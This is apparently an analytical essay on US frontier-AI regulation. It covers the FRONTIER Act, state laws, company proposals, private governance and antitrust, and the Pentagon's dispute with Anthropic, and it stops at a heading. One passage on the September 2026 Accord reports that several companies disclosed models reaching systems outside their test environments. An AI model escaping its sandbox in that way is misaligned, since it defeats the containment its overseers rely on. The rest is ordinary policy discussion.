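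At least every six months, the verifier would send a report to the developer and the government at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes before officials saw it. The developer would then have 14 days to explain how it will correct any problems, and the verifier would have another 7 days to say whether the response is adequate. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

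The bill does not plainly require the developer to carry out the verifier's recommendations. It leaves the government to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. Until those rules exist, a developer that ignores its verifier would mainly face pressure from the published version of the report and the possibility of an emergency order if the danger is imminent.

The definition of "good enough" is also unusual, because it requires the safeguards to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a model promised $300 billion in benefits and had a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, the expected damage would be $100 billion and the model would pass. A regulator that capped the probability of such a disaster might reject it. The benefits could also go mostly to the company and its customers while everyone else shared the risk.

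Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill because it licenses verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. Verifiers can change their tests as models change, without waiting for Congress. The government also would not have to hire all the specialists itself.

The weakness is that the developer chooses and pays its own verifier. The government could withdraw a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to be unsafe, and would write rules on conflicts of interest. But the bill protects verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Having only a few large developers makes supervision easier, but it also makes verifiers dependent on them. A verifier that earned equal amounts from two clients would lose half its income if one left, and there might be only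 a handful of other companies to replace it.

There may also be too few qualified verifiers. The duty to hire one begins a year after the government licenses the first organisation that has capacity for a client, so the duty would never begin if no organisation qualified.

### Emergency orders

The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce stop a company from developing, releasing or internally using a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would take effect as soon as the company received it and last up to 45 days. The company could ask for a hearing within the first 10 days, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to decide. After that, a final order could last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it on new findings. Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

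Courts could do little at first to check these strong powers. They could hear constitutional claims against a provisional order, but could not otherwise review it until the Secretary had issued a final one. An official could therefore keep a competitor of a politically favoured company out of the market for six weeks. The Secretary serves the president and would also appoint the under secretary in charge of daily supervision. If corporate and state power merged as Bremmer fears, the under secretary would be independent of the companies only as long as the president was.

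The bill would also limit the government. Its emergency procedure would be the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That would protect companies from improvised orders, such as the release restrictions the government has already used, but it could cause problems if a danger did not fit the definition.

### The bill's prospects and the case for government testing

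The bill has three sponsors from each party. The House referred it to two committees on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no later action. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, but Trahan is already revising it for the next Congress, in which Democrats will control the House.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes another version, a Senate draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. In October Senator Maria Cantwell presented her own framework.

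Congress could also have the government do the testing itself. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a proposal by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. Under the proposal, developers above a certain level of computing power would have to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before selling them. A government tester does not depend on the developer for income, and it can use secret knowledge about weapons that no private firm should have.

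But a government agency would have to compete for staff with the companies it tests, and a shortage would delay every release. If testing took 4 weeks and the agency could handle only one model at a time, the fifth developer in the queue would wait 20 weeks to finish testing. A licensed private verifier could instead work at each company throughout development. Governments could also combine the two approaches, with private verifiers doing the routine work and government laboratories testing for the few abilities that involve state secrets.

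### Three state laws and the fight over preemption

While Congress debated, California, New York and Illinois passed their own laws. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), all three concern transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and all frontier developers to publish a report when they release a new model. Frontier developers must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens someone's life. The law also protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties but generally allows only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Illinois's SB 315 covers the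 same subjects, so a developer that operates in all three states has to satisfy three authorities.

The federal bill would cover somewhat different companies than California's law, which counts a frontier developer as large if its revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A company with revenue of $100 million a year that had spent $1.5 billion on AI in three years would be large only under the federal bill. One with $600 million in revenue last year and $800 million in AI spending over three years would be large only under California's law.

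These differences matter because the July version of the FRONTIER Act would preempt, or displace, state laws on the same subjects. It would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the three state laws. States could still regulate the businesses that use AI, protect children and apply their general laws. Their attorneys general could also receive developers' reports and sue under the federal act. The July bill would let anyone report an incident to the government in confidence, but it does not protect employees who report dangers.

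Preemption has divided supporters of federal rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports an industry estimate that displacing state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue, which the trade group expects because it assumes companies would adopt AI faster. The estimate covers state AI laws in general and is of little use for estimating what three laws for the largest developers cost. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI*, also argues for a single federal statute that overrides the states. His employer, the libertarian Cato Institute, considers a patchwork of state rules costly and confusing.

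Opponents fear that Congress would freeze weak rules in place. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes an earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan, which a safety group thought did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia objected at a panel in December that three years is a lifetime in AI. The July bill has no time limit, so his objection applies to it even more strongly.

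On 19 November Trahan proposed a compromise. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), her new summary makes the federal rules a floor, so more protective state laws would survive. She has not released the full text. Someone would have to decide which law protects people more, which will not always be obvious. For example, a state might require reports within 24 hours but only for deaths, while the federal rule might allow 72 hours but cover many more incidents.

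### What Anthropic and OpenAI proposed in November

On 30 November 2026, two of the companies these laws would supervise asked for stricter limits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined five principles for legislation. He rejected a pause in AI development because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful systems first, and because he believes companies can build AI safely. He argued instead for slowing development enough to make it safe.

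Under his outline, developers would have to assess risks before training a model, using it internally or selling it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and embedded evaluators would have access similar to an employee's. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) adds that the government could block a model's training or use if its abilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. That power goes further than the FRONTIER Act, which requires the Secretary to find an imminent catastrophic risk before stopping anything.

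Amodei also wants federal rules to leave states free to pass stricter ones. Companies would remain liable for harm even if they followed the rules.

His most unusual proposal is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to help build its successors. This addresses the feedback loop behind Cotra's argument, and it would slow development most when progress is fastest. If each model generation takes 26 weeks and depends on help from the one before, a 90-day wait, about 13 weeks, would lengthen the cycle to 39 weeks and cut the number of generations a year from 2 to about 1.3. If AI had shortened the cycle to 4 weeks, the same wait would lengthen it to 17 weeks and cut the number from 13 to about 3.

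The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the older model during the wait. Lawmakers would also have to define "help build", since an engineer who asks the new model to fix a data-centre cooling system may be contributing to the next model. To check compliance, an outsider would need to know when training ended and what the company's staff did with the model afterwards.

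Anthropic planned to try a wait of only 14 days on its own, and it postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that Amodei was prepared to extend the delay if safety and security had not improved enough by then. A company that slows down alone gives its competitors time to catch up, which best explains why it might want a law requiring what it could already do voluntarily.

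*People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI, proposes a limit on how capable AI may become relative to people. Society could raise the limit as safety measures and human abilities improved. At each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further. OpenAI would begin with monitorability, which is how well people can follow what a model is doing.

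OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds using a measure called perplexity, combined with other tests. A language model gives a probability to each possible next piece of text. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the pieces that actually came next, so a better predictor has a lower perplexity. If a model gave the correct pieces probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the geometric mean is √(1/2 × 1/8) = 1/4 and its perplexity is 4, which means it was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely pieces.

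Perplexity takes little computing power to calculate, and the result is hard to dispute if everyone uses the same text and splits it into pieces in the same way. But it measures how well a model predicts text, and danger depends on what the model can do. Developers can train a model to carry out long tasks, such as breaking into a computer network, without making it any better at predicting ordinary text. A limit based mainly on perplexity could miss that improvement, so regulators would have to rely heavily on the other tests to identify dangerous models.

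OpenAI did not propose a number for the limit or name anyone to enforce it. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the idea high-level and said its details would matter a lot. OpenAI's best argument for common rules is that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its competitors follow comparable standards. It said that pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

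### Do fixed costs favour the giants?

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, writes that Amodei's plan was poorly received outside Anthropic. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan regulatory capture. His reason, which VandeHei and Allen (2026) quote in *AI leaders beg*, is that the rules would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". He also thinks the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

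Suppose testing, audits and reports cost every company $20 million a year. That would be 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year, and 50 percent for one that takes in $40 million. The large company could recover the cost by raising its prices by a tenth of a percent, while the small one would probably have to close or sell itself. If the rules applied to everyone, Sacks would be right, and the rules would increase the concentration that made supervision seem necessary.

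Size thresholds are supposed to prevent this. In a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office, co-sponsor Scott Franklin says the FRONTIER Act covers only the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. The small company in the example has revenue of $120 million over three years, above the bill's $50 million threshold. But it would need a safety framework and an annual audit only if it had also trained a frontier model and spent $1 billion on AI in those three years. That is over eight times its revenue, so a company funded by its sales would fall far short of the spending threshold.

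For a startup that lives on investors' money, the $20 million might be half of its revenue but only 6 percent of its AI spending. Spending is the better comparison because it shows what investors are already willing to pay. A giant that spends $10 billion a year on AI would pay 0.2 percent, so the startup's burden would be thirty times as heavy relative to its spending. That is a real disadvantage, but the other 94 percent of the startup's AI budget is a much higher barrier to entry.

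The bill is less clear about companies that adapt someone else's model. It counts the computing power used in a model's original training as well as in later fine-tuning. A small firm that fine-tunes an open-weight frontier model might count as a frontier developer, even though it used little computing power itself. It would not need an audit, because it spends far too little, but it might have to publish reports and disclose incidents. Congress could remove the doubt by counting only the computing power that each company used. Without that change, Sacks's worry about custom models has some basis, even though the bill is aimed at the largest developers.

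Thresholds protect small companies by leaving some dangerous models unsupervised. A developer that built a leading model as cheaply as DeepSeek built R1 might fall below every limit. The bill makes this worse because officials may raise the thresholds but never lower them. If better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations today would take 0.5 × 10^26 in two years, which is half the limit. A company could then build an equally dangerous model without having to file even an incident report with the government.

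Regulators could reduce the problem by adding a capability test, so that the rules would also cover a small developer whose model passed a dangerous threshold. Anderljung and colleagues had already said that the definition should consider more than computing power. But every developer near the threshold would then have to test its models to find out whether the law applied, which would bring back part of the fixed cost.

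Sacks's charge of capture also concerns motive. Some of what the companies ask for would hurt them more than their smaller competitors. If every developer had to stop at the same level of ability, a follower 12 weeks behind would reach that level 12 weeks later, erasing the leader's technical advantage. A company that only wanted to burden startups would ask for paperwork instead. But competition would then depend more on price, brand and existing customers, which favour established companies. Who gains would depend on the details of the law, many of which the companies' proposals leave open.

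### Critics who want stronger limits

Other critics think the companies have asked for too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. He and Senator Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent systems permanently. In their view, Amodei's waiting periods and thresholds would only delay systems that companies should never build.

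In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi questions Amodei's premise that careful work and moderate caution can make the risks very small. Amodei hopes competitors will adopt Anthropic's good practices. But by staying near the front, the company also pushes competitors to develop AI faster, and thezvi considers even its best practices woefully inadequate. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, and that some want to stop training new ones.

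The disagreement is over whether anyone could prove that a system far more capable than people was safe. If testers can do that, thresholds let society benefit from each model once its safeguards are ready. If they cannot, regulators using thresholds might approve an unsafe model because nobody had found the problem. A ban would not rely on such approvals, but the government would still have to define the forbidden level of ability and measure whether a model was approaching it.

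Enforcing a ban would also require most of the same powers as supervision. Officials would have to know who was training large models, get inspectors inside the companies and be able to stop a training run before it finished. One missed training run could defeat the purpose of a ban. Supporters of a ban therefore have good reason to want the registration, inspection and emergency powers that advocates of supervision propose, even if they would use them to enforce a much stricter rule.

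## The view that private governance beats a central regulator

Anyone able to influence an agency that could block a model or stop a training run would gain a great deal. Public-choice economists, who treat officials and politicians as people with their own interests, expect the regulated industry to gain that influence in most cases. Some writers on AI policy conclude that competing private bodies should do most of the regulating while the government supervises them.

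### Stigler's theory of capture

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that an industry usually acquires regulation and shapes it for its own benefit. A government can give companies things they cannot easily arrange alone, such as a ban on new competitors. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines and had not approved a new trunk line since 1938. In return, companies give politicians money and votes. Most people never object, because each loses too little to notice.

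Suppose a licensing rule keeps new AI developers out of the market, and 200 million customers each pay $2 a year more as a result, or $400 million in total. Five established firms gain $60 million each, or $300 million in total, and the other $100 million is spent on paperwork, which makes the country poorer. Each firm would still pay up to $60 million a year to keep the rule, while no customer would pay more than $2 to get rid of it. If the firms spend $10 million each on lobbying, customers could match them with 25 cents apiece. Hardly anyone will, because one person's 25 cents makes no difference and finding out about the rule takes an evening.

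The theory has failed in some cases, as in 1978, when Congress deregulated the airlines although most major carriers opposed it. A safety rule for frontier models also has a different pattern of costs and benefits, because a few firms bear the costs while the benefits are spread across the public. Suppose a testing rule costs the five firms $60 million each and spares 200 million people an expected loss of $2 each. The rule is worth $400 million and costs $300 million, but by Stigler's logic the firms will fight it, the public will barely notice, and it will fail. His theory therefore predicts that worthwhile rules will be blocked as readily as it predicts that industry will capture the rules that pass. His followers can answer, as Sacks does, that fixed costs hurt small competitors more, so the largest firms may want the rule after all.

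### Ball's case against a single AI regulator

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) applies public-choice economics to AI. Ball stresses that companies can capture regulators without corruption, because regulators meet the same company experts year after year, know less than those experts, and find it hard not to defer to them.

Ball worries more about other industries pressuring a central regulator than about AI firms doing so, because he thinks technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that keep competitors out. Universities, hospitals, banks, lawyers and media companies stand to lose business to AI. If a single agency had power over every frontier system, these industries could each press it to slow AI down, for example by requiring a licensed professional to review the output. Ball thinks elected legislators should settle such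 conflicts openly. He made his judgement of technology companies in early 2025, before leading developers asked the federal government for new regulation and relief from antitrust law in the same season.

Ball also doubts that a government agency would have the money and equipment for the job. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the chip export controls, has had bipartisan support, yet Congress has underfunded it and its computer systems are outdated. He accepts that government can hire good people, as the British and American AI safety institutes did.

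His most general argument is that regulation is a service, and that people who distrust other monopolies assume without much thought that only a monopoly can provide it. The comparison is weakened by the fact that a company choosing among competing regulators may want a lenient one, whereas shoppers want good products.

### How the scheme would work

Under Ball's proposal, the government would authorise and oversee several private bodies, which could differ in price, technical standards and ways of checking compliance. Developers could choose whether to join one. Each body would check that its members met a heightened standard of care, and members would be protected from tort claims (civil lawsuits for harm) when users misused their models. For example, someone defrauded with the help of a certified model could sue the fraudster but not the developer. Members would still have to obey consumer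 protection and civil rights law.

The private body would oversee the whole company, including models that only its staff use. Ball prefers this to rules for particular models because a model's weights may change almost weekly. Many thresholds based on a model's characteristics would also have missed the first "reasoning" models, which owed much of their ability to further training after the initial run. Ball credits the idea of competing regulators to *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The FRONTIER Act also uses licensed private verifiers, but it would require the largest developers to hire one and would give them no comparable shield.

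A developer would join if the protection were worth more than the cost. Suppose that without a certificate, courts would make it pay $60 million a year for harm caused by misuse of its models. A strict certifier requires $30 million of safety work and charges a fee of $5 million, so the developer comes out $25 million ahead. A lenient certifier offers the same protection for the same fee but requires only $10 million of work, which leaves the developer $45 million ahead. The developer will choose the lenient certifier, and the strict one will have to relax its standards or close.

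The government could change this by withdrawing a lenient certifier's authorisation and its clients' protection. Each client would then have spent $15 million for nothing. If this happens with probability p, the lenient certificate is worth 45 − 60p million dollars, which is less than the strict certificate's $25 million when p is greater than one third. Officials would therefore have to catch more than one in three lenient certifiers. They would have only a few certifiers to watch, but recognising a weak safety standard takes much of the expertise that Ball hopes to find outside government.

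People harmed by misuse have no say in the choice of certifier. If the strict certifier's safety work prevented half the harm, victims would have to bear the other $30 million unless they could recover it from whoever misused the model. Stigler's theory gives a reason to be suspicious of such a liability shield, because a handful of developers would gain a great deal from it while the losses fell on scattered people who do not yet know they will be victims. The agency that authorises the certifiers would also be a single public body, which both the certifiers and their clients would have good reason to lobby.

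### The warning from credit ratings

Credit-rating agencies had similar incentives before the 2008 financial crisis. They judged how likely a bond was to default, and the sellers of the bonds paid them. From 1975, US regulators tied some of their own rules to the ratings of agencies they recognised, so a high rating brought legal advantages as well as a good reputation. A bank that disliked the rating it expected from one agency could go to another. According to the official US inquiry into the crisis, 83 percent of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 later lost that rating.

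More competition may have made credit ratings worse. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) studied the years in which Fitch took market share from Moody's and Standard & Poor's. As Fitch grew, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings became less useful for predicting default. This is direct evidence against the assumption that competing private evaluators will raise one another's standards.

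An AI certifier might be under even more pressure, because it would depend on as few clients as the FRONTIER Act's verifiers. Its mistakes could also stay hidden longer. Bonds default often enough for investors to compare ratings with results, but a certifier that ignored a one-in-a-hundred chance of catastrophe would probably look competent for years.

Private certification has worked better when the people paying for it also bore the losses. Fire insurers backed Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical equipment in Chicago in 1894, and the insurers lost money when a badly made product burned down a house. A law could give AI certifiers a similar reason to be strict by making them, or the insurers that chose them, pay part of the damages when a certified developer's model causes harm.

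### What California enacted

On 9 September 2026 California adopted two laws on private AI auditors. One of them, SB 813, creates a class of designated auditors called independent verification organisations. The state's Government Operations Agency must set criteria for choosing them and procedures for suspending them by January 2028. Under the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a developer may pay its own assessor at market rates, but the payment may not depend on the result. Each organisation must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on any change in funding relevant to its independence.

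The law does not require developers to hire one of these organisations, and it lacks the legal protection central to Ball's plan. One version from 2025 made certification a defence against claims for injury or property damage. Under a later version, certification created a presumption of reasonable care that the victim could try to rebut. Under the enacted text, an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case.

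Dropping the shield protected victims' right to sue, but it also removed much of the developers' reason to take part. Suppose an audit counts only as evidence and cuts a developer's expected liability by a quarter, or $15 million. The strict certificate from the earlier example costs $35 million in fees and safety work, so no developer would buy it for the liability savings alone. The lenient one costs $15 million and breaks even. A developer might still want a strict audit to reassure customers or prepare for a federal law.

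According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), the bill's source was Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he published his framework. Seven senators opposed the January version, which would have created a new state commission. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records no votes against the final text in the Senate and six against it in the Assembly. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the law a voluntary framework and the first of its kind in the country.

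The companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors who check the controls a company needs to comply with state law. From January 2029, only auditors on a public state register may sell or carry out such audits. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not review their own work or have a financial interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They must tell the client what they could not examine, keep their evidence for ten years, and let their employees report misconduct to the state. The agency can remove from the register an auditor that breaks the rules and refer it to the attorney general, but it must first give the auditor a chance to correct the problem or contest the removal.

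Lawmakers weakened one safeguard before passing the law. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, but the enacted law bans job negotiations only for people still working on the audit. An auditor who hopes to join the company afterward therefore has a reason to judge it leniently. The required report also goes to the client instead of the public.

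The state has until 2028 to publish its criteria and until 2029 to open the register. Those are long waits in an industry where a lead can disappear within a year, which is a problem for anyone who favours private governance because it adapts quickly. But the delay comes from the state's part of the arrangement, and a new public regulator would also need time to write rules and hire staff.

### How private governance differs from self-regulation

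Private governance and self-regulation are easy to confuse because both leave much of the checking to people outside government. Under self-regulation, however, no public body decides who is fit to check a company.

| Arrangement | Who sets the standards | Who checks the company | What the government does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | The company or its industry | The company, or an outsider it chooses | Enforces only the general law |
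| Ball's private governance | Competing private bodies | The body that the developer joins | Authorises and oversees the bodies |
| California's two laws | Auditors, within state criteria | An auditor, if the company hires one | Registers auditors and can remove them |
| Central regulator | A public agency | The agency | Supervises and punishes the company directly |

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September 2026, is self-regulation. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

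Each company promised four layers of control:

- It will monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, with controls for cyber, biological and chemical threats and for unintended hacking.
- An internal team will check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator will assess them as well.
- An independent committee of the board will receive the findings and make sure that the company acts on them.

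The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed that models reached systems outside their test environments, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and these disclosures clearly prompted the passage on hacking.

The Accord is two pages long and creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding". The law firm Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) finds no formal enforcement mechanism and mentions commentators who doubt that the controls are strict or clear enough. Kumari's *US AI accord* points out that it does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe one method of testing, so a company can choose its auditor and, within broad limits, decide what the audit covers.

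The promises might still have some legal effect. The FTC has long treated broken public promises, such as those about privacy, as deception. It could try the same argument against a signatory that never hired an auditor, but it would have a much weaker case against one that hired a lenient auditor, because the Accord does not define a good audit.

### Why a joint slowdown looks like a cartel

Competitors that meet to set safety standards face some antitrust risk, and much more if they agree to slow down. Amodei proposed in September 2026 that frontier developers in democratic countries coordinate their pace. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts treat an agreement whose only purpose is to limit output as illegal in itself, however good the reasons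 for it. If the limit is part of a legitimate joint project, courts apply the "rule of reason" and weigh its benefits to competition against its harms. Companies that jointly fund safety research and set their own timetables therefore face much less legal risk than companies that only agree to build more slowly.

A cartel and a sincere safety agreement can look the same from outside. Suppose two developers each spend $2 billion a month on building better models. If one halves its spending alone, it saves $1 billion but loses $3 billion in sales to the other. If both halve their spending, each saves $1 billion and neither loses customers, but those customers wait longer for better models. Both companies would want this deal even if they cared nothing about safety, so a court cannot tell from the deal alone why they made it.

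Antitrust lawyers disagree about how a court would rule. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* quotes John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, who thinks the developers hurt their own case by talking about a slowdown instead of shared safety protocols that happen to delay releases. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, believes agreements to prevent a catastrophe eventually increase output and that existing doctrine protects such agreements.

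Cooperation on safety can also lead firms to do less than they could. Carmakers worked together on cleaner exhaust technology and then agreed not to do better than the law required, for which the European Commission fined them about $1 billion. AI developers that wrote a common safety standard might likewise agree, openly or not, not to exceed it.

### What an exemption would allow

Developers can probably cooperate a good deal without an antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites a 2014 policy statement in which the US antitrust agencies said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. By analogy, developers could warn each other about a model's vulnerabilities or exchange incident reports. The statement does not settle whether they could coordinate release dates or the pace of development.

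An exemption could let the companies agree on how much computing power to use for training, which kinds of training runs to attempt, and how far to let AI improve AI. They could also agree on checkpoints, where a model with a specified dangerous ability must pass certain tests before any participant develops it further. Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The companies' requests had gone further by October, when Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that they had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown.

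The idea has had a poor reception. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies want both regulation and an exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety with Anthropic and Google. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules under a waiver. Sacks called the request a pretext for a cartel. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under Biden, thinks the law already permits genuine safety work.

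Officials at the Justice Department have considered new guidance instead, and companies can also ask the department to review a specific plan. This would protect them less than an exemption, which only Congress can newly create. Guidance tells companies how an agency intends to use its own powers, but it does not stop state governments or private plaintiffs from suing. Lawsuits are a real risk, and The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a new one over alleged coordination among leading developers to slow AI progress.

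Ball thinks private governance bodies could help here by passing safety information between developers that are afraid to share it directly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already does some of this. An intermediary would not make a joint slowdown lawful, though, because competitors can also collude through a third party.

An antitrust exemption also would not oblige anyone to slow down. A developer could refuse to join, or could leave when it fell behind, and foreign companies could carry on. If Congress set the same limits by law, companies could comply without an exemption, since each would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with its competitors. On this point antitrust law favours external regulation over private agreements.

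### Does self-regulation forestall law?

Critics say that voluntary promises take pressure off legislators to act. The circumstances of the Accord give this view some support. By the time of the Accord, the FRONTIER Act had been before the House for two months, and Trump, who opposed new safety rules, presented the Accord as proof that companies could police themselves. A promise without penalties can also go unkept for years before anyone finds out, as Khan's example of Meta shows.

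Defenders reply that companies can begin controls and audits at once, while Congress has passed nothing and California's criteria are more than a year away. Early audits would also show legislators which methods work before they make any compulsory. The Accord acknowledges that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Ball argues that the realistic alternative to a modest private scheme is the present lack of rules, not an ideal regulator.

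This reply would be stronger if the Accord were specific enough for outsiders to tell whether a company had kept its commitments. But two signatories, Anthropic and OpenAI, have not treated it as a replacement for legislation. Within about two months, both were calling for common limits on how developers build advanced AI. The charge fits the politicians who welcomed the Accord better than it fits these two companies.

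Ball's plan could delay later laws in another way. It needs a statute to begin with, but once developers had a liability shield worth tens of millions of dollars a year to each of them, they would have a strong reason to fight any legislator who tried to take it away.

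## Can a government make a leading AI firm obey?

Bremmer and Chesterman believe AI firms are outgrowing governments, which implies that a leading developer could refuse a government's demand and carry on. Bradford's view implies that it could stall for a while but would eventually have to give in. Until recently, the best evidence came from other industries. In 2026, the US government made demands of Anthropic and OpenAI that both companies had reasons to resist, and the European Union gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models.

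Punishing a firm is easier than making it obey. A government that replaces one supplier with another has punished the first, but has not made it do what the government asked.

### Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the two signed an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

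The contract terms let the military use a special version of Claude, Claude Gov, for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. Anthropic could not enforce these terms technically or see what the military asked the model to do.

In September 2025 the Pentagon insisted on a new contract term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons by itself, and that legislators had not written surveillance law with AI's abilities in mind. The Pentagon held that the law already limits what the military may do, and that a supplier should not add its own limits. In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered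 his department to put the new term into every AI contract.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He threatened to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label normally reserved for companies tied to foreign adversaries, and to cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners. Alternatively, he threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make companies put national defence orders first. Hegseth suggested that the law would also let him compel Anthropic to supply Claude without its restrictions. Judge Rita Lin, who later heard the case in California, pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, because the first treated the company as a danger to national security and the second as essential.

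Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred any company that does business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

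Hegseth had chosen to exclude Anthropic rather than compel it. On 3 March he signed formal designations under two different laws, and the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The written case for calling the company a risk was a four-page memorandum from Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, dated 2 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the contract they were still negotiating.

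Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth at most $100 million a year. The company told the court that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least twenty times as much. Nearly all of that loss would come from the order telling other companies and agencies to avoid Anthropic. A home government can do this kind of damage even to a firm that barely depends on government sales, because it can threaten the firm's other customers.

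### How two courts reached opposite results

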